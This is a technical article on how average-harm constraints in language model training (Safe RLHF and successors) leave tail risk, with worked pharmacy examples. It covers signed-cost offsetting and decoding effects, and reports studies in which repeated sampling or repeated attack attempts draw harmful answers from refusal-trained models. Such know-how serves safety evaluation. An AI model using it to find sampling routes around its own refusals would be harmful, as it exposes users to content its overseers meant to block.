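# Limits on expected harm and tail risk in sampled language model outputs

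## Random generation and the expected-harm constraint

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues the text it receives. Chat assistants run on these models and normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Developers who want to limit harm therefore tend to work with averages. They score each answer for harmfulness and train or test the model until the mean score over many prompts (the texts that users send) and many random answers falls below a chosen limit. This is an expected-cost constraint. It is practical because developers can estimate a mean from a sample and reduce it with standard training methods. But the mean does not show how harm is distributed across individual prompts and answers.

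### How chance enters an answer

A model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already in place. A rule then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the step repeats until the answer ends. Write x for the prompt and y for an answer made of the tokens a₁, a₂, …, a_T. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

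π(y | x) = π(a₁ | x) × π(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × π(a_T | x, a₁, …, a_T−1)

The symbol π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the model's probability distribution over answers to a given prompt.

In an example with invented figures, a customer asks a pharmacy's chat assistant whether a certain medicine is safe with alcohol, and the correct answer is no. The model gives the first token "No" a probability of 0.90 and "Yes" a probability of 0.10. After "Yes", there is a 0.80 chance that the answer stops and a 0.20 chance that it goes on to correct itself with a proper warning. The bare "Yes" therefore has a probability of 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. If every other answer is harmless, 0.08 is the prompt's harm probability, the chance that a sampled answer is harmful. For any prompt x, the harm probability is the sum of π(y | x) over all harmful answers y. Nobody can compute this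 sum for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. In practice, people estimate it by sampling answers and measuring the fraction that are harmful.

The figure of 0.08 also depends on the decoding setting, the rule that turns next-token probabilities into text, so a harm probability is incomplete unless the setting is stated. The assistant in the example draws each token in proportion to its probability. Other settings first sharpen or flatten the probabilities using a temperature parameter, cut off unlikely tokens, always take the most probable token (greedy choice), or produce several drafts and select one. Under greedy choice, the pharmacy's answer would begin with "No" every time, and the harm probability of this prompt would drop to zero even though the network is the same.

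A judge assigns each answer a cost based on how harmful it is. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another model. The pharmacy's judge is a pharmacist who gives harmful answers a cost of 1 and all others a cost of 0. Costs can also be graded or negative.

Finally there is the prompt distribution, the mix of questions that arrive. Suppose 70% of customers ask about opening hours, 25% about a standard dose and 5% about alcohol, each in the same words, with harm probabilities of 0, 0.004 and 0.08. The average harm rate weights each harm probability by how often its prompt occurs:

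0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.004 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.005

One answer in 200 is harmful. In symbols, the expected-cost constraint is

E[c(x,y)] ≤ d, with x drawn from the prompt distribution and y drawn from π(· | x),

where c is the cost and d the limit. With costs of 0 and 1 the left-hand side is exactly the average harm rate, so a pharmacy that sets d at 0.01 passes with room to spare. The expectation covers two sources of chance, namely which prompt arrives and which answer the model happens to draw for it. It does not cover a change in the mix of prompts, a different decoding setting or a mistaken judge. All of these stay fixed inside the formula.

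### Constrained decision processes

The expected-harm constraint comes from the theory of Markov decision processes, which describe a controller that moves through a series of states and picks an action in each. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gives a general treatment of controllers that optimize one objective while keeping the expected values of others within set limits. Its examples come from engineering, where the objectives include delay and throughput. Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the distribution of starting states is the prompt distribution.

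When a constraint limits only an expectation, the optimal policy may still take penalized actions in some runs. The 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with two states. In the left state, the controller can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main objective and −1 on the constrained one. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the constrained score must average at least zero. Suppose three quarters of runs start on the left. Always moving right breaks the limit because the constrained score averages −0.5. Never moving is allowed but averages only 0.25 on the main objective. The best permitted policy moves right in a third of the runs that start on the left, which averages 0.5 on the main objective and exactly zero on the constrained one. It therefore takes the penalized action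 in a quarter of all runs, and the surplus from runs that start on the right offsets the penalty.

The same policy is no longer permissible if 90% of runs start on the left, because its constrained score then averages −0.2. Likewise, if questions about alcohol rise from 5% to 15% of the pharmacy assistant's traffic, displacing questions about opening hours, its average harm rate rises from 0.005 to 0.013, which exceeds its limit even though the model hasn't changed.

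Such problems generally involve this kind of randomizing, but only to a limited extent. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, if any policy meets M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomizes. A single harm limit therefore requires at most one extra action. Limiting an average also differs from limiting each run. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), constraints on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle, the rule that an optimal plan should remain optimal from every later point onward. Constraints on the sample path, meaning the course of an actual run, do not have this defect.

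### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) carried the expected-harm constraint over to language models by adapting reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training shifts the language model toward answers with high predicted reward. For *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels trained a separate cost model, which scores answers for harm during the language model's training.

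The cost model gives each answer a signed score. Dai and colleagues assign a cost of zero to a hypothetical answer exactly between safe and unsafe. Training pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and that of safe answers below it. A logistic function converts the score to the probability that the answer is unsafe, which is 50% at a cost of 0, about 95% at +3 and about 5% at −3. Zero is therefore a meaningful threshold for a single answer, but much less so for an average, because negative scores cancel positive ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, which looks safe even though the cost model scores one of the ten as clearly harmful.

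The paper's first version of the objective is to maximize expected reward while keeping the cost at or below zero for every prompt and every answer the model might draw. Dai and colleagues remark that guaranteeing this is "not straightforward using RL methods", and they substitute a constraint on the expected cost, which they call a surrogate. They add a constant d to the expected cost and require the sum to be at most zero, so a larger d makes the limit stricter. (In later papers, such as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), d is the limit itself, as in the formula above.) The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. The paper presents d as a means of controlling the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly. A stricter limit lowers the average cost, but because of the cancelling just described, it doesn't fix the share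 of harmful answers.

To solve the constrained problem they use a Lagrangian, a standard device that turns a constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight; Altman (1998) had studied the same approach for constrained decision processes. Write J_R for the expected reward and J_C for the expected cost measured from its limit, so that J_C is positive when the model violates the constraint. Training alternates between two moves. It adjusts the model to lower −J_R + λJ_C, and it adjusts the weight λ, the multiplier, by the rule

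ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × J_C

where α is a small step size. In the second round λ started at 0.5 and α was 0.04. With those values, an average cost 2 points over the limit raises λ by about 4% in one update, to 0.52, and harm weighs more in the next adjustment of the model. An average 2 points under the limit lowers λ by about the same proportion, and helpfulness regains weight. A moving average of the cost model's scores supplies the estimate of J_C. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the identical rule to models that take images as well as text.

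This adjustment seems to help. When Dai and colleagues instead fixed the weight on cost in advance, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100, the extreme values sacrificed one objective to the other, and the middle values still did worse than the moving multiplier. The multiplier λ, however, depends only on the average violation. The other half of the procedure still penalizes individual harmful answers in proportion to their cost, but λ starts to fall once the average is under the limit, regardless of how the remaining harm is distributed.

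Human labellers found 53.08% of answers to the evaluation prompts harmful before the three rounds and 2.45% after them. These are average harm rates on prompts that the researchers had chosen partly for their difficulty. During training, the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.2, which flattens the probabilities, whereas the paper's plots of reward and cost on the evaluation prompts use greedy decoding. The average constrained during training and the average in those plots therefore belong to different distributions of answers.

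### Four claims about safety

People say a model meets a safety constraint in at least four senses. Below, h(x) is the harm probability of prompt x, and the last column applies each claim to the pharmacy with a 1% limit.

| Claim | Formal statement | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| The average is low in training | The mean cost of the training draws is at most d | True if those draws showed a rate near 0.5% |
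| The average is low with high confidence | The procedure delivers a model with E[c(x,y)] ≤ d with probability at least 1 − δ | Open until someone runs a suitable test |
| Each prompt's harm probability is low | h(x) ≤ ε for every x | False at ε = 1%: the alcohol question has 8% |
| No harmful output can occur | c(x,y) = 0 for every answer y with positive probability | False |

Safe RLHF trains a model to keep its average cost low. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out that it does not formally guarantee that the finished model satisfies even the expected-cost constraint. The average tracked during training is an estimate, based on the same prompts and scores used to adjust the model. Their method, HC-RLHF, holds back part of the data, trains a candidate model on the rest, and then uses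 the held-back data to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost. If the bound is over the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

With δ = 0.05, the 95% guarantee means that if the whole procedure were repeated many times with fresh data, at most one run in twenty would return a model whose true expected cost is above the limit. It does not mean that 95% of the model's answers are safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF as replacing the expectation constraint with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, but HC-RLHF keeps the limit on expected cost and adds a confidence level to it.

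A limit on each prompt's harm probability is much stricter than a limit on the average. If h(x) is at most ε for every prompt, the average harm rate is at most ε under any mix of prompts, so the pharmacy's limit would still hold in a week with more questions about alcohol. A low average, however, does not guarantee a low harm probability for every prompt. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model under an expected-cost limit of 0 and tested it on 2,000 prompts with five answers each. The mean cost was −0.58, within the limit, with a reported spread of ±16.70. They attribute the wide spread partly to the objective, which targets the expected cost and gives less weight to the variance. Five answers are also too few to show that a given prompt's harm probability is low, because a prompt with a harm probability of 8% gives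 five harmless answers in a row about two times in three. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, treat the cost as a random variable whose mean is "only a single statistic" of its distribution, and conclude that the usual constraint guarantees nothing about the worst outcomes. They constrain the distribution itself, an approach that can put extra weight on measures such as CVaR, the mean cost within a chosen worst share of outputs.

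That no harmful output can occur is what the first version of the Safe RLHF objective demanded, and the mathematics of the averaged version shows why training of this kind will not deliver it. RLHF normally includes a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Liu and colleagues derive the best policy for a given multiplier λ under such a penalty:

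π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp[(r(x,y) − λc(x,y)) / β]

Here π_ref is the reference model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. An exponential of a finite number is never zero, so any harmful answer that the reference model could produce keeps some probability in the optimal policy at every finite value of λ. The average cost can still fall a long way. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.1, for instance, each extra unit of cost makes an answer about 55 times less likely relative to an equally helpful one.

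## What a low average allows in the tail

An unlikely harmful answer adds little to the average harm score, so a model can meet a limit on that average and still produce such answers. How much harm the limit allows depends mainly on whether scores can be negative and whether the harm is spread over many prompts or concentrated in a few.

### Markov's inequality

When no cost is below zero, a limit d on the mean also limits the tail. For any t above zero,

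P(c ≥ t) ≤ E[c] / t ≤ d / t

By Markov's inequality, the probability that an output's harm score c is at least t is at most the mean score divided by t. Outputs that score at least t contribute at least t × P(c ≥ t) to the mean, and the rest contribute at least 0 because scores are never negative. If a judge grades the harm of answers from 0 to 100 and the mean is at most 0.5, then at most 5% of answers score 10 or more and at most 0.5% score 100. If every score is 0 or 1, the bound at t = 1 equals the average harm rate.

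The inequality also applies to prompts, because a harm probability is never negative. Under the pharmacy's 1% limit, questions with a harm probability of 8% or more can make up at most 12.5% of the traffic (the alcohol question makes up 5%). An assistant can meet the limit even if 1% of questions always get a harmful answer, as long as the rest never do.

The mean also bounds CVaR, the average cost of the worst share α of outputs. Those outputs contribute α × CVaR to the mean, so if costs are non-negative, CVaR is at most E[c] / α. For the worst tenth of outputs, that is ten times the mean. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), 90 runs have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, well under a limit of 25, but the worst tenth averages 100, exactly the maximum the bound allows.

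They also measured the gap in practice, on simulated robots rather than language models. They trained robots to navigate around hazards with five standard algorithms, all designed to keep the expected cost of a run under 25, and then tested each trained policy for 100 runs. Only CPO's policies had a mean cost under the limit. Their mean was 19, but their worst tenth of runs averaged 139. On the same task, three other algorithms had mean costs of 47 to 52 but somewhat better tails, at 110 to 134. CPO's policies also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for those three. The robots chose their actions deterministically in these tests and the layout changed from run to run, so the result is closer to variation between prompts than between answers to one prompt.

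### Signed costs

Markov's inequality fails when costs can be negative, as they can in the cost model of Dai and colleagues. If 99% of outputs cost −5 and 1% cost +400, the mean is

0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × 400 = −0.95

which satisfies a limit of zero. The harmless outputs have in effect built up a credit of 4.95, and the harmful ones can spend it. They could cost up to +495 each before the mean rose above zero. If the harmless outputs scored −10 instead, the harmful ones could cost up to +990, although nothing about the harmless outputs has changed in a way that would matter to anyone.

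A floor under the costs restores part of the bound. If no output can cost less than −B, adding B to every cost makes them all non-negative, and Markov's inequality gives

P(c ≥ t) ≤ (d + B) / (t + B)

With a floor of −5 and a limit of zero on the mean cost, at most about 1.2% of outputs can have a cost of +400 or more. The same formula puts almost no limit on the share of outputs with costs just above zero, where outputs start to count as unsafe, because the bound approaches 100% as the threshold t approaches zero. A model with 95% of its outputs at +0.1 and 5% at −5 has a mean of −0.155 and meets the limit, even though the cost model classifies 95% of its outputs as unsafe. Lowering the limit to −3 with the same floor means that at most 40% of outputs can have a cost of zero or more. But a learned cost model usually has no built-in floor, so somebody has to impose one for these figures to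 hold.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one experiment, they started from a language model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its outputs were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer, because the weight on cost does not rise while the average is under the limit. When they instead applied a constraint to every prompt and counted negative costs as zero, the number of unsafe outputs fell.

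### Concentration on a few prompts

Even when costs are only 0 or 1, so that no negative cost can offset a harm, very different models can have the same average over prompts. For example, two models could both have an average harm rate of 0.001 over 1,000 equally common prompts. Model A has a harm probability of 0.001 on every prompt, while model B has a harm probability of 1 on one prompt and 0 on the other 999.

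A test with one draw per prompt gives an expected count of one harmful output for both models. (For B the count is always exactly one. For A it varies, and 37% of such tests find nothing.) The difference becomes obvious with more draws. If p is the harm probability of a prompt, one draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore

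1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this is 63%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected harmful outputs, one draw per prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harmful outputs, 1,000 draws per prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts with at least one harmful output after 1,000 draws each | about 63% | 0.1% |
| Average harm rate if B's bad prompt grows to 10% of traffic | 0.001 | 0.1 |

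Which model is worse depends on what the operator can do about it. B's problem is easy to find, and filtering one prompt would remove it. Until then, everyone who sends that prompt gets a harmful answer, and a change in traffic can multiply the average rate a hundredfold. A's rate stays the same whatever the traffic, but there is no prompt to block, and anyone who sends A the same prompt often enough will probably get a harmful answer.

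These two models are the extremes. For any average rate h and any number n of draws per prompt, the expected share of prompts that yield harm at least once is lowest, at h, when all the harm comes from prompts that always fail, and highest, at 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, when every prompt has the same rate of harm. In this example, the share can be anywhere from 0.1% to 63%, and the average doesn't determine where in that range a model falls.

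In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied where real models fall, using data from repeated attack attempts on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over prompts, it shrank much more slowly for most of the systems, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. They prove that this happens when enough prompts have success probabilities very close to zero, because those prompts are still failing long after the others have succeeded. If the exponent is 0.5, for example, cutting the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because every prompt succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts and its average fell faster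 than any power law.

The repeated-draw formula holds when draws are independent and p is fixed. Separate conversations that start from the same prompt at the same decoding setting fit these conditions well, but follow-up questions within one conversation don't, because earlier answers become part of the next prompt. The right value of p depends on what the customers ask. If ten pharmacy customers all ask about alcohol, p is 0.08 and the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. If ten customers arrive at random from the usual mix, p is the average rate of 0.005 and the chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%.

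A popular assistant produces so many outputs that even very small probabilities of harm matter. With p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1 million draws, the expected number of harmful outputs is 1, and the chance of at least one is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers for a day's traffic and approximates the chance of at least one harmful output by np, which comes to 1. The approximation is good when np is small, but at np = 1 it gives 100% instead of 63%. With 3 million draws, the actual chance is about 95%.

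### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues also ran what seems to be the clearest experiment on this with language models. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and sent them in their original wording, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Five open-weight models, all trained to refuse such requests, answered each one once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, giving more than 15 million sampled answers. A judge model fine-tuned for this test set scored each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and an answer counted as harmful at 0.75 or above. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

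| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, four of the five models give harmful answers to only a handful of requests, but under repeated sampling they do so for 18% to 74% of requests. The models' ranking also changes. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but that this changed after 1,000 draws per request. By 10,000 draws, Llama was about ten percentage points worse. The two had tied under greedy decoding, so a buyer who compared one answer per request would have had no reason to expect this gap.

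The right-hand column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so a request counts the same whether one answer was harmful or all of them were. Llama-3.1-8B's 74% would be consistent with an average harm rate as low as 0.0074%, if each of those requests produced a single harmful answer. Requests that produced no harmful answers can still have a nonzero harm probability, since a request with a probability of 1 in 10,000 yields 10,000 harmless answers 37% of the time. To estimate these probabilities with fewer draws, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which samples from a less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference. They also forecast risks over queries that nobody has tested.

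The comparison also changes both the decoding method, from greedy choice to sampling, and the number of answers, from one to 10,000. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the number of answers. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B at a temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, none of three judges rated any answer harmful. With 100 answers per request and the same decoding settings, the judges found at least one harmful answer for 100%, 80% or 50% of the requests, depending on the judge.

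The size of the increase is uncertain, though, because the judges disagree. The judge behind the 100% figure counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and some of the answers that Nguyen and colleagues inspected were incoherent. Their own informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The repeated-draw formula also applies to a judge's mistakes, since each draw is another chance to make one. With 10,000 independent draws per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests to a model that never produces harm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can err. Their figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, which is some reassurance, because if false alarms were spread evenly over requests, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have pushed it higher. But the judge may make more mistakes on other models' answers, so false alarms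 could still have inflated the other figures in the table.

Smaller studies agree that one answer per prompt is too few, but differ on how many are enough. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful responses at every temperature it tested and concludes that three or fewer samples per prompt can't establish reliability. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. Ten answers may well be enough to learn how a model usually responds to a prompt, but they are far too few to detect the harms in the Angell experiment, because a harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in only about one in a thousand sets of ten answers.

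All five models in that experiment are fairly small, none was tested as a reasoning model, and every request was a single turn chosen to be harmful. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users of a large commercial assistant would see harm. The gap between the risk from one draw and the risk from many is more general, since it follows from the formula whenever harm probabilities are small but not zero.

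### When the average is the right quantity

An operator who wants to minimize total damage should still look at the average, because the expected total over N outputs is N × E[c] however the harm is distributed, even if the outputs aren't independent. For that goal, the average already gives rare, severe harms their proper weight. Models A and B each produce an expected 1,000 harmful outputs per million, so if every harmful output does the same damage, the operator has no reason to prefer either model. A 1% chance of a harm of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 10,000 also both average 0.01, so they lead to the same expected loss over many outputs.

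The argument is correct if the cost measures damage, but most costs in use don't. A signed score like the one in Safe RLHF expresses how confidently a model classifies an answer as safe or unsafe. In an average, a very safe answer to one customer can therefore offset a harmful answer to another, even though it repairs none of the harm. Severity labels come closer to measuring damage but still fall short. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) sorts harms into three levels. Minor harm can mean slight personal discomfort, while severe harm affects whole groups and calls for national or international resources. If a developer codes the levels as 1, 2 and 3 and takes the mean, three cases of slight discomfort count as much as one national emergency. Suppose 1% of outputs cause minor harm and 0.01% cause severe harm. With costs of 1 and 3, the severe outputs account for about 3% of the mean. With costs of 1 and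 1,000,000, which may be nearer the truth, they account for almost all of it.

A cost of 0 or 1 ignores the severity of harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades harm on four levels that combine the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm, and it reports the severity of failures separately from their rate. On malicious prompts, the training method it proposes moved failures from the highest level toward the low one. A judge that labels both levels as harmful would not detect this shift, only the method's other benefit, a lower rate of unsafe outputs.

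Average harm reflects total damage only if damage also adds up from one output to the next. Dangerous information may do most of its damage the first time it gets out, so that a thousand further copies matter little. The number of different prompts that have yielded harm is then a better guide to the damage than the number of harmful outputs. By that measure, model A, with about 632 such prompts after 1,000 draws each, is far worse than model B, with one. In other cases, concentrated harm can be worse. If a thousand patients in one town receive the same wrong dose, the local hospital may be unable to treat them all, though it could have coped with a thousand unrelated minor errors spread over a year.

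An operator who relies on a limit on average harm must also be able to tolerate variation around that average. If an output with a probability of 10⁻⁶ does a million units of damage and all other outputs do none, the expected damage over a million draws is a million units, but there is a 37% chance of no damage and a 26% chance of two million units or more. A large insurer with many such risks may find this acceptable, but it is not acceptable if a single occurrence is irreversible. Limiting the average is most defensible when a few outputs cannot do serious damage and developers have time to notice a problem and retrain the model before losses build up. Even a perfectly scaled average is hard to measure when rare outputs dominate it. In the example above, the true mean is one unit of damage per output, but a test of 10,000 outputs would miss the harmful one 99% of the time and give an estimated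 mean of zero.

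## How temperature, truncation and selection change the risk

A limit on harm covers only the decoding setting at which it was checked. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 creates a different policy, even though the network itself is unchanged. The new policy may be more or less harmful, depending mainly on whether the model's harmful answers are likely or unlikely.

### The formulas

At each step the network gives every token v in the vocabulary a score z_v, known as a logit. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gives the standard formula for sampling at temperature T:

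p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities, p(v). For any other temperature, the same result comes from raising each p(v) to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

A token that is four times as likely as another at T = 1 is sixteen times as likely at T = 0.5 and only twice as likely at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so sampling approaches greedy decoding. Software usually treats T = 0 as greedy decoding because the formula would divide by zero.

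Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. If S is the set of tokens that survive, the new probabilities are

q(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u in S} p(u) for v in S, and 0 for every other token.

In top-k sampling, S contains the k most probable tokens. In nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, S is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. The nucleus shrinks to one token when that token alone reaches the threshold and grows when the probability is spread over more tokens, whereas k stays fixed. Samplers usually truncate because the full distribution has a long tail of very improbable tokens, and occasionally picking one can derail the text (Grover).

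Developers often combine these rules. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gives the recommended settings for Alibaba's Qwen3 models as a temperature of 0.6, a nucleus threshold of 0.95 and a k of 20.

### Why harm can rise or fall with temperature

The effect of temperature is easiest to see if each answer is a single token, so the model makes only one choice. The table gives the harm probability for three invented prompts.

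| Probabilities at T = 1 | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Very high T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal 0.98; 20 harmful answers at 0.001 each | 0% | 0.002% | 2% | 39% | 95% |
| Harmful answer 0.4; six safe answers at 0.1 each | 100% | 73% | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| Refusal 0.5; harmful answer 0.3; 20 meaningless fragments at 0.01 each | 0% | 26% | 30% | 17% | 5% |

The 39% figure comes from sampling at a temperature of 2, which replaces each probability with its square root before renormalising. The refusal gets a weight of √0.98 = 0.990, and each of the twenty harmful answers gets √0.001 = 0.0316, for a total of 0.632. The harmful share is therefore 0.632 / (0.990 + 0.632), or 39%. If a harmful answer is the most likely one, raising the temperature lowers its probability, and greedy decoding is the worst setting because it always picks that answer.

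In general, a small increase in temperature raises the risk of harm exactly when the mean of ln p is lower among harmful answers than among safe ones, with both means taken at the current temperature. Let H be the sum of p^(1/T) over the harmful answers and S the same sum over the safe ones, so that H/S is the odds of harm. The rule holds because the derivative of ln(H/S) with respect to 1/T is the harmful mean minus the safe mean. In the example with meaningless fragments, raising the temperature first increases the risk and then reduces it. At low temperatures nearly all the safe probability belongs to the refusal, which is more likely than the harmful answer, but at high temperatures most of it belongs to fragments, which are less likely.

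Truncation can also raise or lower the risk. For the prompt whose refusal has probability 0.98, a nucleus threshold of 0.95 keeps only the refusal and reduces the probability of harm to zero. For the prompt whose most likely answer is harmful, a threshold of 0.5 keeps that answer and one safe answer, which raises the probability of harm from 40% to 80%. When a setting combines temperature with truncation, their order also affects the risk. For the first prompt, truncating at 0.95 and then applying a temperature of 2 gives a harm probability of zero. Applying the temperature first gives 37%, because the flatter distribution brings 18 of the 20 harmful answers into the nucleus.

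For models trained for safety, refusal is probably the most likely response to most openly harmful requests. That would explain why greedy answers looked so good in the experiment by Angell and colleagues. But greedy decoding offers no protection on requests that a model tends to answer.

### Tempering tokens and tempering whole answers

Real answers take many steps, and the temperature acts on each one separately. The pharmacy assistant gives its harmful answer in two steps. It generates "Yes" with probability 0.10 and then stops with probability 0.80. At T = 2 these probabilities become 0.25 and 0.67, so the harm probability of the alcohol question rises from 8% to 17%. That question then contributes 0.83 percentage points to the average harm rate. The pharmacy would exceed its 1% limit if the harm probability of the dosage question also rose from 0.4% to above 0.67%.

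Sampling each token v in proportion to p(v)^(1/T) does not give the same distribution as sampling whole answers y in proportion to π(y | x)^(1/T). *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves this and calls the belief that they are equivalent a common misconception. To see the difference, suppose a model opens with a refusal with probability 0.4, and the refusal has only one possible ending. With probability 0.6 it opens by agreeing to help, then picks one of three equally likely harmful answers, each with an overall probability of 0.2.

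| Temperature | Harm when tempering each token | Harm when tempering whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 68% |

Lowering the temperature makes this model more harmful when it is applied to each token and less harmful when it is applied to whole answers. The model begins with an agreeable opening with probability 0.6, which leads to three equally likely answers, and refuses with probability 0.4. At T = 0.5, tempering each token squares the probabilities of the two openings, giving 0.6² = 0.36 for the agreeable one and 0.4² = 0.16 for the refusal. After normalization, the probability of an agreeable answer rises to about 0.69. Tempering whole answers squares each answer's probability before adding them up, giving 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for the agreeable answers and 0.16 for the refusal, so the probability of an agreeable answer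 falls to about 0.43. Greedy decoding picks the agreeable opening, although the refusal is the most probable single answer.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the general difference in one line. With α = 1/T, an answer has probability

p(y)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_L) under token tempering, and p(y)^α / Z under whole-answer tempering,

where L is the number of tokens, each Z_t rescales one step and Z rescales all answers at once. The two agree only if the product of the Z_t is the same for every answer. In the tree, the factor for the final step is 1 after the refusal opening but 1/3 after the agreeable one, and dividing by 1/3 triples the weight of the harmful answers. As *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves, sharpening whole answers favours openings whose continuations are concentrated on a few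 possibilities, compared with sharpening each token. The gap closes as an answer nears its end, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two rules coincide on the last token.

Refusals are often formulaic, so the tree may be fairly realistic. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began with the same few words. Whole-answer tempering at a low temperature might therefore favour refusals more than the ordinary temperature setting does. It is slower, because nobody can compute Z directly. Karan and Du approximate whole-answer tempering by repeatedly regenerating the answer from a random point onward, then accepting or rejecting the new version based on how likely it and the old one are. Their tests cover mathematics, code, science questions and general helpfulness, so the effect on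 harmful requests remains an open question.

### Carrying a bound from one setting to another

Suppose a developer has established a limit on harm for policy π and wants to know what it implies for π′, the same network at another setting. The answer depends on how far apart the two distributions are. One measure is the total variation distance, which for a given prompt is

TV = ½ Σ_y |π′(y | x) − π(y | x)|

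This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of answers. For costs between 0 and 1,

E_π′[c] ≤ E_π[c] + TV

The change in expected cost is the sum over answers y of c(y) × (π′(y | x) − π(y | x)). Answers that become less likely contribute zero or less. Each of the others has a cost of at most 1, and the probability they gain adds up to TV, so the expected cost rises by at most TV. If costs run from −B to C, the same argument gives a bound of (B + C) × TV. Averaging TV over prompts gives a bound for the average harm rate.

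A different inequality uses the largest likelihood ratio, M, the greatest value of π′(y | x) / π(y | x) over all answers. If costs are never negative,

E_π′[c] ≤ M × E_π[c]

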